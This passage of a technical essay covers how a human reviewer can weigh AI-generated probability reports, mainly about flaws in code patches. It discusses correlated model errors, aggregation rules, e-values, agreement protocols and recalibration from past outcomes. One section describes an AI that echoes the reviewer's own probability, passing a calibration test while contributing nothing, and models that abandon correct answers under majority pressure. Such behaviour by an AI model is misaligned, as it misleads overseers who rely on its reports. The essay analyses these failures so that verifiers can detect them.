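These numbers are approximate, because the formula's derivation assumed normally distributed signals and most of these judgements were either right or wrong. The forecasting figure also overstates the models' similarity, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But this can hardly explain all of the 0.77, since human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

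Unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on questions where people often disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, with a correlation of 0.46.

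Asking one model repeatedly is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Choosing AIs that differ

An obvious response is to consult models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

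p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two sources each accept 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is the same for both kinds of claim. They both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, 8.2% if ρ = 0.26 and 9.8% if ρ = 0.36. One acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5. Two acceptances multiply the odds by 20 if the errors are independent, 10 if ρ = 0.26 and 8.6 if ρ = 0.36.

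Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations within and across model families, using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity. With that method, pairing models across families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as whether they shared a family, so replacing a good second model with a worse one from another company can easily increase the number of shared errors.

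Other results are mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Kohli's three most similar pairs also came from different developers.

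Measuring the similarity between models directly seems to work better than judging it by who developed them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately. Pairs that shared less structure by this measure also gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. A verifier can use this method without any resolved cases.

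A verifier can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The verifier can detect those six shared errors, but the other four look like ordinary agreement. The method therefore gives only a minimum for the rate of shared errors, and two models that never accept both a claim and its opposite can share many errors and still score zero.

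Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations also do not determine how often three or more models all fail together, for the same reason that pairwise overlaps could not separate 27 from 81 above. All 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure of all 67 models.

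Each of 79 science questions was answered correctly by at least one model when the models had options to choose from, but all the models failed on ten of the questions when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often AIs fail together on open-ended work such as reviewing code.

### What the reports cannot reveal

All these estimates use information from outside the reports on the case at hand. The reports alone don't determine how to combine them. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows this with two reporters who each see one bit and a claim that is true exactly when the bits differ. In a software version, a patch connects two programs, each of which uses an old or a new message format with equal probability, and the patch has a flaw exactly when the formats differ. One AI sees the first program and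 another sees the second. Together, what they saw determines whether the patch has a flaw, but each correctly reports a 50% chance, the same as an AI that had seen neither program.

Confident reports can be just as ambiguous. Suppose eight of 100 patches have a flaw. One AI reports an 80% chance of a flaw for each of five patches, four of which are flawed. A second AI does the same for another list of five, also with four flawed. Both AIs are calibrated at 80%. If the only patch on both lists is a sound one, then any patch that both AIs put at 80% is certain to be sound. If the two AIs always rely on the same evidence, such a patch has an 80% chance of being flawed. No formula that uses only the two reported probabilities can be right in both cases.

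### Guarantees for the worst case

A verifier can still choose a rule that limits the loss of accuracy. Arieli and colleagues compare each rule with an ideal forecaster who knows how the reports arise and sees all the evidence behind them. The rule's *regret* is its average Brier score minus the ideal forecaster's, which equals the average squared difference between their probabilities. *Minimax-regret aggregation* means choosing the rule whose largest regret, across all situations the verifier's assumptions allow, is smallest.

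Someone who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 1/4 whatever happens, so their regret can never exceed 1/4. In the two-bit example, the ideal forecaster, who sees the evidence, scores 0, and no rule can do better than 1/4. So with no restriction on how the reports arise, a verifier can get the best possible guarantee by ignoring every report. Arieli and colleagues show that the worst case is just as bad when regret is measured against a forecaster who sees only the reports and knows how they arise.

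Much better guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions. These are the worst-case regrets for two reports:

| Assumption | Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always answer 50% | 0.25 |
| One party has all the other's evidence | Average the probabilities | 0.0625 |
| One party has all the other's evidence | Give more weight to the more extreme report | 0.0225 |
| Evidence is independent given the truth | Add the log-odds, times 0.517 | 0.0226 |
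| Evidence is independent given a hidden condition | Add the log-odds, times 0.585 | 0.0255 |

The second assumption is that either the AI has read everything the reviewer has or the reviewer has read everything the AI has, but the verifier doesn't know which. Averaging does worst when one party knows nothing and reports 50% while the other knows the truth, which puts the average 25 points off. A better rule, from Arieli and colleagues, has the best possible guarantee under this assumption. It weights each probability x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of that if the reports are more than 40 points apart. It combines the reviewer's 43% and the AI's 80% into 65%.

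Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, propose log-odds rules, which add the log-odds of two reports and multiply the sum by a number between 0.5 (geometric pooling) and 1 (upco). The best multiplier is close to 0.5 because the verifier doesn't know the prior, and a multiplier of 1 would count the prior twice. With a multiplier of 0.517, reports of 43% and 80% combine into 64%.

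In the last row, the evidence is about something that makes a flaw more or less likely, such as whether the developer is careless. The verifier doesn't know how often careful and careless developers produce flaws. Chen, Peng and Tang prove that no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234 in that case, so their 0.0255 is close to the best possible.

A regret of 0.0255 still allows a typical distance of 16 percentage points from the ideal answer. In the running example, even the full model of the report improved the Brier score by only 0.029 over ignoring the AI. The log-odds rules also don't protect against shared evidence, since they assume conditionally independent evidence. They mainly help a verifier who doesn't know the prior. A reviewer who knows that the base rate is 20%, and that the AI started from it and has separate evidence, can divide out the prior and get the exact answer of 92%.

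More reports do not help a verifier who doesn't know the prior. Arieli and colleagues prove that, as the number of conditionally independent reports grows, the best guarantee goes back towards 1/4. Suppose three quarters of a large group of AIs report 75% and the rest report 25%. Calibrated AIs would produce this split in one situation where the prior is 50% and the claim is true, and in another where the prior is 70% and the claim is false. An ideal forecaster would be almost certain of the answer, but a verifier who doesn't know which situation applies can't do better than guess. Learning the prior would settle the question.

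### Averaging e-values

A weaker guarantee, based on e-values, holds however much the reports overlap. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the claim is false, so large values are evidence for the claim. A correct likelihood ratio is an e-value. For example, the reviewer's tool warns about 20% of sound patches, and a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. It stays silent about the other 80%, and silence has a likelihood ratio of 40/80 = 0.5. The average over sound patches is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

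Since e-values are never negative and average at most 1 for sound patches, a reviewer who orders an expensive inspection whenever the e-value reaches 20 will inspect at most 5% of sound patches on average.

The statisticians Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang worked out how to combine e-values. The average of several e-values is an e-value however they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The product is guaranteed to be an e-value if, when the claim is false, the reports are independent or each report's expected value given the earlier reports is at most 1.

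Three reports of 9 have an average of 9 and a product of 729. Suppose all three AIs respond to the same pattern, which occurs in 90% of flawed patches and 10% of sound ones. They report 9 when they see it and 1/9 when they don't. On sound patches, each AI's report has a mean of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, so it is a valid e-value, and so is the average of the three. The product is not, because it equals 729 on 10% of sound patches, and an e-value can reach 729 on at most 0.14% of them. The average is exactly right here, since the three reports repeat one finding with an e-value of 9. If the three findings were independent, 729 would be right and averaging would discard most of the evidence.

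The guarantee applies only if each AI's ratios are e-values, which a verifier can check on past patches known to be sound. It limits only how often sound patches get high values, and doesn't give the probability that a particular patch is flawed. In the example of the two lists, a report of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 46. The sound patch on both lists therefore gets an average of 46, although the two reports together prove that it has no flaw. This doesn't break the guarantee, because it happens to one sound patch in 92 and the guarantee allows one in 46.

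Limiting false alarms also doesn't prevent missed flaws. A reviewer who is more worried about releasing a flawed patch should take the reciprocal of each ratio, which measures the evidence for "no flaw", and average the reciprocals instead. If the original ratios are correct, that average can reach 20 for at most one flawed patch in 20.

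## Exchanging probabilities until both sides agree

The rules so far take one report from each party. A reviewer and an AI can also take turns, each stating a new probability after hearing the other's. Because each probability depends on what the speaker has seen, the exchange can convey evidence that neither party describes.

### Aumann's theorem and the back-and-forth

Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

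The proof uses the smallest set of possibilities that both people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's possible observations divide this set into groups, and in every group that person would give the claim the same probability p, because otherwise p would not be common knowledge. So the claim has probability p over the whole set. The second person's observations divide the set differently, but by the same reasoning the claim has probability q over the whole set, so p = q.

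The theorem doesn't cover how two people would reach common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can do so by taking turns stating their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other's. This always ends in agreement if each person has only finitely many possible observations.

Suppose there are nine equally likely kinds of patch, and only kinds 3 and 4 have a flaw. The AI can tell whether a patch belongs to kinds 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The reviewer can tell whether it belongs to kinds 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know this setup. The actual patch is of kind 1.

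| Turn | Statement | What the listener concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI: 1/3 | Not kinds 7–9, which the reviewer had already ruled out |
| 2 | Reviewer: 1/2 | One of kinds 1–4, so the AI still considers 1–3 possible |
| 3 | AI: 1/3 | Not kind 4, or the AI would now be certain of a flaw |
| 4 | Reviewer: 1/3 | Nothing new |

The AI's second statement is the one that changes the reviewer's mind, even though it repeats the first. *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives examples in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of turns and then suddenly agree.

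This makes the method fragile. Suppose the patch is of kind 4 and the AI ignores what the reviewer says. It states 1/3, hears 1/2 and states 1/3 again, when it should have moved to 100%. The reviewer concludes that the patch is one of kinds 1–3 and lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 33%, although the two parties' evidence together proves there is one. The essay *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* objects that each party must know exactly how the other's observations divide up the possibilities, and that one mistake ruins every later step. Telling each other the evidence looks easier. The objection is stronger for a verifier, because a shared prior plus that knowledge of the AI amounts to a full model of the report, which the verifier lacks.

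### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked whether such conversations might have to be absurdly long. If both parties keep stating their current probabilities, they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages before their probabilities lie within ε of each other, with a chance of at least 1 − δ. For agreement within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, that is 1,000 messages. The number does not depend on how much either party knows.

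The proof tracks the average squared probability over everything that might be true. When a listener responds to a statement, this average rises by the average squared difference between the listener's new probability and the one just stated. Each message therefore adds more than δε² as long as these probabilities differ by more than ε with a chance of at least δ. The average cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

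Each side can also say only whether its estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" relative to that of an imaginary observer who has heard the conversation but seen no evidence, though the bound then has a much larger constant.

Aaronson assumes a shared prior and uses it to measure the chance of agreement. If that prior is wrong, the parties expect to agree but may not. If Bob says 5% and Alice answers 90%, Alice should also expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%, which is unlike an ordinary argument. The computation is also infeasible. Aaronson describes how parties with limited computing power can imitate the exchange, but the running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

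### Replacing the shared prior with calibration

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, keep the conversation and drop the shared prior. Their protocol runs over a long series of cases:

1. The AI examines a patch and states a probability.
2. The reviewer, who has other evidence, answers with a probability.
3. They alternate until two successive numbers are within ε of each other.
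4. Both learn whether the patch had a flaw, and move on to the next one.

Each party must satisfy *conversation calibration*. Among the cases in which the AI has just said 80% and the reviewer answers 50%, half the patches must have a flaw. For every other pair of numbers, the answer must likewise match the share of flawed patches, and the same applies when the AI answers the reviewer. In practice, the other party's numbers are grouped into ranges. The condition depends only on the last two numbers in the conversation, so there are few enough groups to check against resolved cases.

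Suppose this exchange of 80% and 50% occurs in 100 cases, so 50 of the patches have a flaw. The average Brier score is 0.34 for the AI's 80% and 0.25 for the reviewer's 50%. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point gap. So whenever many conversations continue because of a large gap, the next round must be noticeably more accurate. Since the Brier score can't fall below zero, this can happen only a limited number of times. With enough cases, all but a share δ of the conversations end within 2/(δε²) rounds. This is Aaronson's argument with counts of real cases in place of a prior. Bayesians who share a correct prior satisfy the condition automatically.

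An algorithm can make any model approximately meet the condition, whoever it talks to, by using past outcomes to adjust the model's answers. A human reviewer's answers can only be checked against the condition. If people find numbers awkward, the parties can exchange recommended actions such as "release" and "inspect", and stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. The bound is then about 1/(δε).

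On the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases are enough for the guarantee to hold, which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. That figure allows for an adversary choosing the cases, so ordinary work should need far fewer, but a reviewer with 40 past patches still can't rely on the theorem.

### When agreement pools the evidence

The two AIs that each saw one message format agreed at 50% without pooling their evidence. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition that rules this out. Two parties' evidence is *substitutable* if learning one party's evidence improves a forecaster's Brier score no more when the forecaster already has the other party's evidence than when they don't. This must hold however far each party has narrowed down what the other may have seen.

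In the formats example, the second format is worth nothing by itself and 0.25 to someone who knows the first, so the condition fails badly. Suppose instead that the AI looks for a pattern that occurs in 40% of flawed patches and 10% of sound ones, independently of the scanning tool. Learning whether the AI found it improves the Brier score by 0.017 for someone without the tool's result and by 0.014 for someone with it. Here the condition holds, and the exchange works. Starting from the base rate of 20%, an AI that found the pattern reports 50%. The reviewer infers that the AI found it and moves from 43% to 75%. The AI then infers that the tool gave a warning and also moves to 75%, the correct probability given both findings.

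The theorem is much weaker for approximate agreement. If the average squared gap between the two probabilities is g, each party's average squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10 × (g/4)^(1/3). To guarantee a typical distance of at most ten percentage points, the typical gap must be no more than about 0.006 of a percentage point. Real cases may do far better than this bound, but the formula gives no useful guarantee to two parties who stop when they roughly agree.

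A reviewer can at least consider whether the two parties' evidence is likely to be substitutable. If both look for signs of careless coding, their evidence probably overlaps and is substitutable. But if the flaw could lie in how two modules fit together, and each party has read only one of them, their agreement gives little reason to trust the probability they agree on.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sets a more modest target. Over a long series, the final forecasts should be about as accurate as the best rule of a chosen kind that uses both parties' information, such as the best weighted sum of everything both can measure. This requires that whenever such a rule beats a constant forecast, some rule using only one party's information also beats it, at least slightly. Weighted sums always satisfy this condition. Each party must also be calibrated, and among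 cases with the same last two numbers exchanged, no rule of the chosen kind based on that party's own evidence may do better than the number it stated. The final forecasts then meet the target, whatever process generates the cases.

Conversation is necessary for this result. *Collaborative Prediction* gives a case in which each party's best forecast and the best joint forecast are all weighted sums, yet no pooling rule or other formula applied to the two separate forecasts can match the joint one. However, the target may be too low to matter. With the two message formats, the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the parties meet the guarantee without learning anything.

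*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that both conditions hold only for problems easy enough that a fixed amount of communication would be enough to choose well. As the amount needed grows, the benefit from agreement can shrink exponentially.

### Trials with language models and people

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested the exchange on mazes. Two copies of a GPT model each saw a map with half the cells hidden. Over four rounds, they took turns stating either the next move or a probability for each possible move. Stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move for three of the four models tested, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini.

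The researchers then trained a small correction on 100 solved mazes. It took the stated probabilities and the previous message, and returned probabilities closer to conversation calibration. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled every model's success rate compared with the raw probabilities. But much of that gain may have little to do with pooling evidence. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4 nano the correction did about as well as a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the crude rule.

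Passing on the full response, including the reasoning, was worse than either. The success rate was close to zero for both models tested this way, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. So the advice to exchange evidence instead of numbers doesn't always work for language models.

The danger with human partners is that they give up correct answers. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 people estimate the number of shapes in a picture they saw for one second. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's set of likely answers, and revised their range. In one version, people whose range contained the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% when it didn't. In another, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8%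 of the time with the AI's help and 6.4% without.

Noorani and colleagues object to agreement as a goal because it treats the two parties as equals when only the human is accountable for the decision. Their own method limits how often the AI's set of candidate answers omits a right answer the person already had, and how often it fails to supply one the person missed. It widens or narrows the sets as the true answers become known, and needs no assumption about how people revise their answers. This seems a better fit for a reviewer who must sign off on the patch, though it controls only the AI's errors, not the accuracy of the reviewer's final decision.

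### An AI that echoes the verifier

Suppose the reviewer speaks first and says 43%, and the AI always repeats what it hears. The two agree at once. If the reviewer's probabilities are calibrated, the AI's are too, so the AI passes the conversation calibration test without contributing anything. An AI that had useful evidence and ignored it would fail the stricter condition in *Collaborative Prediction*, but a verifier who sees only the probabilities can't check that condition, because doing so requires access to the AI's evidence.

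An AI report that merely echoes the reviewer's own probability does more harm if the reviewer multiplies their odds by it, because this counts their evidence twice. However, checking the resulting probabilities against resolved cases would reveal the mistake.

Language models are more likely to echo in part. Shi and colleagues describe this with the formula

stated probability = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(v − ½)

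where p is what the AI should believe after hearing the other party, v is the number it has just heard, c measures over- or underconfidence and λ the pull of v. If p is 60%, v is 80%, c is 1 and λ is 0.5, the AI says 75%. The reviewer knows v, so with enough resolved cases they can learn that 75% in answer to 80% means 60%. This works for any distortion in which different beliefs lead to different statements. When c is 0 they do not, and no correction can recover what the AI saw. In trials with small models that the researchers had distorted in this way, success fell over the rounds, and a correction using both numbers restored nearly all of it.

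The lost evidence may still be inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined language-model agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the agents' internal activity still represented the premise behind their original answer after they had stopped stating it.

The simplest precaution is to get the AI's first probability before it is shown the reviewer's, as the protocol in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* does by having the model go first. If the AI then only repeats the reviewer's probabilities, the reviewer loses whatever the later rounds might have added but still has that first report.

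## Learning from outcomes how far to trust the reports

A reviewer who records the AI's reports and later learns which patches had flaws can replace some assumptions about the AI with facts. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk state the underlying idea as the *weak prequential principle*, under which a test of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts it issued and on what then happened. Dawid explains in *Prequential Analysis* that "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Under this principle, two AIs that give the same numbers for the same patches get the same score, even if one reasons carefully and the other copies its numbers.

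One test of this kind compares the number of flawed patches with the number forecast. In the running example, the reviewer who took every report of 4 at face value gave each of 60 patches a 75% chance of having a flaw. These forecasts implied 45 flawed patches, but there were 36. If the forecasts were right, the count would have a variance of 60 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 11.25, and so a standard deviation of 3.4, which puts 36 about 2.7 standard deviations too low. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Dawid and Vovk show that this calculation is valid for a long enough record even if the cases depend on each other, provided that each forecast takes account of the outcomes before it.

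They also apply such tests to parts of the record, such as every patch submitted on a Friday. The tester may choose any part, as long as they select each case without using its outcome. Dawid proved in 1985 that two forecasters who both pass on enough different parts must eventually give nearly the same forecasts.

### Testing likelihood ratios

Anyone can check some properties of a large set of likelihood ratios, although a single ratio can't be tested. A commenter in the forum discussion *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* objects that likelihood ratios can't be tested the way forecasts can, because one can count how often 20% forecasts come true, but not how often a particular survey would have reached its conclusion if that conclusion were false.

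Alan Turing found the best-known one while breaking German codes in 1940 or 1941. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, who had been Turing's statistical assistant, reports it as a "simple and curious property". Correct likelihood ratios for a claim average exactly 1 over the cases where the claim is false, which is why they are e-values. To see where the 1 comes from, multiply each ratio by the probability of its evidence when the claim is false, and add up:

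Σ P(evidence | false) × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false) = Σ P(evidence | true) = 1

The ratios average 1 even though they concern a false claim, because a ratio can't fall below 0 but can rise without limit, so a few large ratios balance many small ones. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Good Check on the Bayes Factor* gives an example with two tosses of a coin. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that zero, one and two heads are equally likely. The ratios in favour of the fair coin are 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4 for these three outcomes, which average 1 if the second hypothesis is true.

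Suppose someone has found out which of the 1,000 patches in the running example are flawed, and that the AI reported either 4 or 0.84 (exactly 16/19) for each patch. The correct ratio in each row is the share of flawed patches that got the report divided by the share of sound patches that got it.

| Patches | AI's report | Flawed | Sound | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool's warning | 4 | 36 | 24 | 2.00 |
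| With the tool's warning | 0.84 | 84 | 136 | 0.82 |
| Without the warning | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Without the warning | 0.84 | 76 | 624 | 0.97 |
| All | 4 | 40 | 40 | 4.00 |
| All | 0.84 | 160 | 760 | 0.84 |

Over all 800 sound patches, the reports average (40 × 4 + 760 × 0.84)/800 ≈ 1, so the AI passes. Over the 160 sound patches with a warning, they average 1.32, with a 95% interval from about 1.14 to 1.49. The AI therefore fails for the reviewer, who always knows whether the tool gave a warning.

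Passing is also weak evidence of quality. An AI that reported 4 on a random 5% of patches and 0.84 on the rest, without reading any code, would also average 1. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* gives a generalisation that can detect such an AI. It requires the average ratio over true cases to equal the average squared ratio over false ones. In the table, both are 1.47. For the AI that reports at random, the average ratio over true cases is 1, while the average squared ratio over false ones is still 1.47.

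The average is also unstable when ratios are large. Suppose an AI correctly reports 1,000 for half of flawed patches and one sound patch in 2,000, and about 0.5 for the rest. In a sample of 200 sound patches, there is a 90% chance that none gets a report of 1,000, and the average is then 0.5. If one does, the average is 5.5. *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science* (Hannig and Iyer, 2021) therefore tests one range of ratios at a time. Among patches with a warning, 15% of the sound ones got a report of 4. If the reports were correct, four times that share of the flawed ones, or 60%, should have got it. Only 30% did, so the report overstates the evidence by a factor of two.

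Hannig and Iyer applied their method to published forensic systems. One system compared paint samples from 36 cars, and about 98% of the time it gave a higher ratio to a pair from the same car than to a pair from different cars. But its ratios of around 12,000 overstated the evidence by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A system for comparing glass understated ratios below 10 and overstated those between 10 and 1,000. Opposite errors like these can partly cancel in a single average.

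### Looking for predictable drift

A reviewer can run one more test before any outcome is known, because their probabilities after reading the AI's reports should average to the one they started with. The reviewer starts at 42.9% for each patch with a warning. Taking the reports at face value moves this to 75% on 60 patches and to 38.7% on 220, an average of 46.5%. That is nearly four points above the starting probability, so the starting probability and the AI's ratios can't both be right, although the test doesn't show which is wrong.

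The same idea applies to a language model that revises its own probability as it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure the drift with a regression:

change in probability = constant + M × earlier probability

For a Bayesian, M is zero. A positive M means that a model tends to move further towards whatever it already favoured. He and colleagues used another model to judge the probability expressed at each step of the reasoning. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject when the models reasoned alone. It averaged 0.04 per step on forecasting questions and 0.10 on contested questions of value, and these small effects can accumulate. On the forecasting questions, combinations with a larger M also tended to have worse Brier scores. Forecasts were typically worse than always answering 50% when M was about 0.04.

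The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may drift less. The test also has an obvious gap, because an AI whose answers never change gets a perfect M of zero.

### Fitting a coefficient

Once the tests have found an error, the reviewer can use the same record to correct it. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the simplest correction. If it has rained on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster said 30%, someone who hears "30%" might do best to assume 20%. But the reviewer also has evidence of their own, and the correction should take it into account. A suitable formula is

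log-odds of a flaw = reviewer's own log-odds + a + c × ln(reported ratio)

A standard method called logistic regression finds the a and c that would have given the best total logarithmic score on the resolved cases. With a = 0, the values of c are easy to interpret:

- c = 1 is the face-value update.
- c = 0.5 takes the square root of every ratio, so a report of 4 counts as 2 and a report of 16 counts as 4.
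- c = 0 ignores the AI.

A coefficient above 1 means that the AI understates its evidence, and a negative one means that its reports point the wrong way.

For the 1,000 patches in the table, the fit gives a = −0.01 and c = 0.51, so the reviewer should roughly halve the logarithm of every reported ratio. For someone without the tool, who starts from the base rate on every patch, the same record gives a = 0 and c = 1. The coefficient therefore depends on both the AI and the user's own evidence, so one user can't safely borrow another's.

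Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, and earlier work had corrected for this by multiplying their log-odds by √3. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) borrowed that multiplier for a new set of forecasts, and the average Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.152 to 0.154. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that multiplying log-odds in this way is a special case of *Platt scaling*, which fits a multiplier and a constant to a single forecaster's log-odds.

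Platt scaling corrects miscalibration but leaves out the verifier's evidence, and this omission can do more harm than the miscalibration did. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared recalibrated single forecasters with combinations of two language models. The best recalibrated forecaster matched or beat the best pair in only two of 16 comparisons.

*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) fits a combined formula to forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 share index. The formula gives each of two forecasters a coefficient, which also corrects any over- or underconfidence in the first. A reviewer might want to make the same correction to their own probabilities. At each date, the fit uses only outcomes already known by then, because a formula tested on the cases used to fit it will look better than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns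 of a subtler form of this problem, in which the record contains several forecasts on one question and holding back only one still lets the others reveal the answer. Ten patches to the same module could cause the same problem.

The reviewer can also learn when to consult the AI. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes a rule, learned from past outcomes, for deciding when to use a language model alongside forecasts from other sources. On 4,974 questions, the rule had a Brier score of 0.0732, compared with 0.0757 for those forecasts alone after recalibration.

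### Recalibrating within groups

Recalibration is worth doing for judgements about code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) asked three models how likely it was that code they had generated was secure. The average gap between stated confidence and how often the code was secure was about 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46 to 48 for GPT-4o mini. Almost all of this gap was overconfidence, so a single correction could remove most of it on average.

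But an average can hide errors that matter to the verifier. The AI's report of 4 is right over all 80 patches that get it, but it overstates the evidence both for patches with the tool's warning and for patches without it. A forecast is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen set, where groups may overlap. The reviewer should choose groups using information the reviewer has and the AI may have ignored or already counted, such as the tool's warning, the programming language or the developer.

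The usual method starts with any forecast and repeats one step. It finds a group in which, among patches with roughly the same forecast, the share with flaws differs noticeably from that forecast, and changes the forecast for those patches to the observed share. If those patches make up a fraction w of the record and the gap between the forecast and the observed share is d, the step lowers the average Brier score by w × d². The score can't fall below zero, so the method must stop after a limited number of steps if it ignores small gaps and small groups.

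For patches with a report of 0.84, the single fit with c = 0.51 in the table puts the chance of a flaw at 40.4% with a warning (the true share is 38.2%) and 10.2% without one (the true share is 10.9%). These errors are small because the fit already included the reviewer's own odds, and two steps of the method remove them.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) applied this idea to people who guessed the colour of a card, saw an AI's confidence and guessed again. The researchers adjusted the AI's confidence to make it better calibrated at each level of the person's own confidence. A verifier can do the same by dividing their own probability into a few ranges, without describing the evidence behind it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) forms extra groups from the model's written reasoning, which helps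 only if the verifier can see that reasoning.

More groups mean fewer cases in each. Splitting 1,000 patches into ten groups and ten ranges of report leaves about ten patches in each of the 100 cells, and an observed share of 50% among ten patches has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The forecasting system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* therefore mixes each group's fit with the overall fit, giving the group's fit a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of past cases. That weight is 29% for a group with 20 cases and 85% for one with 280. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* instead uses one multiplier for all groups and fits only the constant separately for each group.

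Recalibration cannot add information that the reports lack. An AI can be calibrated on average while giving its right and wrong answers the same confidence, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found on some of its datasets. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that confidence scores for whole answers can collapse into a narrow range after recalibration. The reviewer then gets roughly the same number for every patch, which may not help distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones even if it is perfectly calibrated.

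### How much a record can support

In the earlier example of the glass examiner, the weight of a declared match grew with the number of tests. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) works through a similar case with real fingerprint results. A recipient who has no data, and assumes only that the examiner has some ability to tell matching prints from others, gives a declared match a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratio rises to 358 once the recipient sees a study in which examiners declared a match for 3,663 of 5,969 matching pairs and 6 of 4,083 non-matching pairs. It stays below the observed ratio of 418 because so few errors leave some doubt about the error rate.

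If the examiner instead reports a ratio of a billion and offers no data, the same kind of reasoning gives the report a ratio of only about 2. The exact figure depends on the recipient's starting assumptions, which Lund and Iyer call placeholders. But no plausible set of tests could confirm a ratio of a billion directly, since that would require measuring how often such reports occur when the claim is false.

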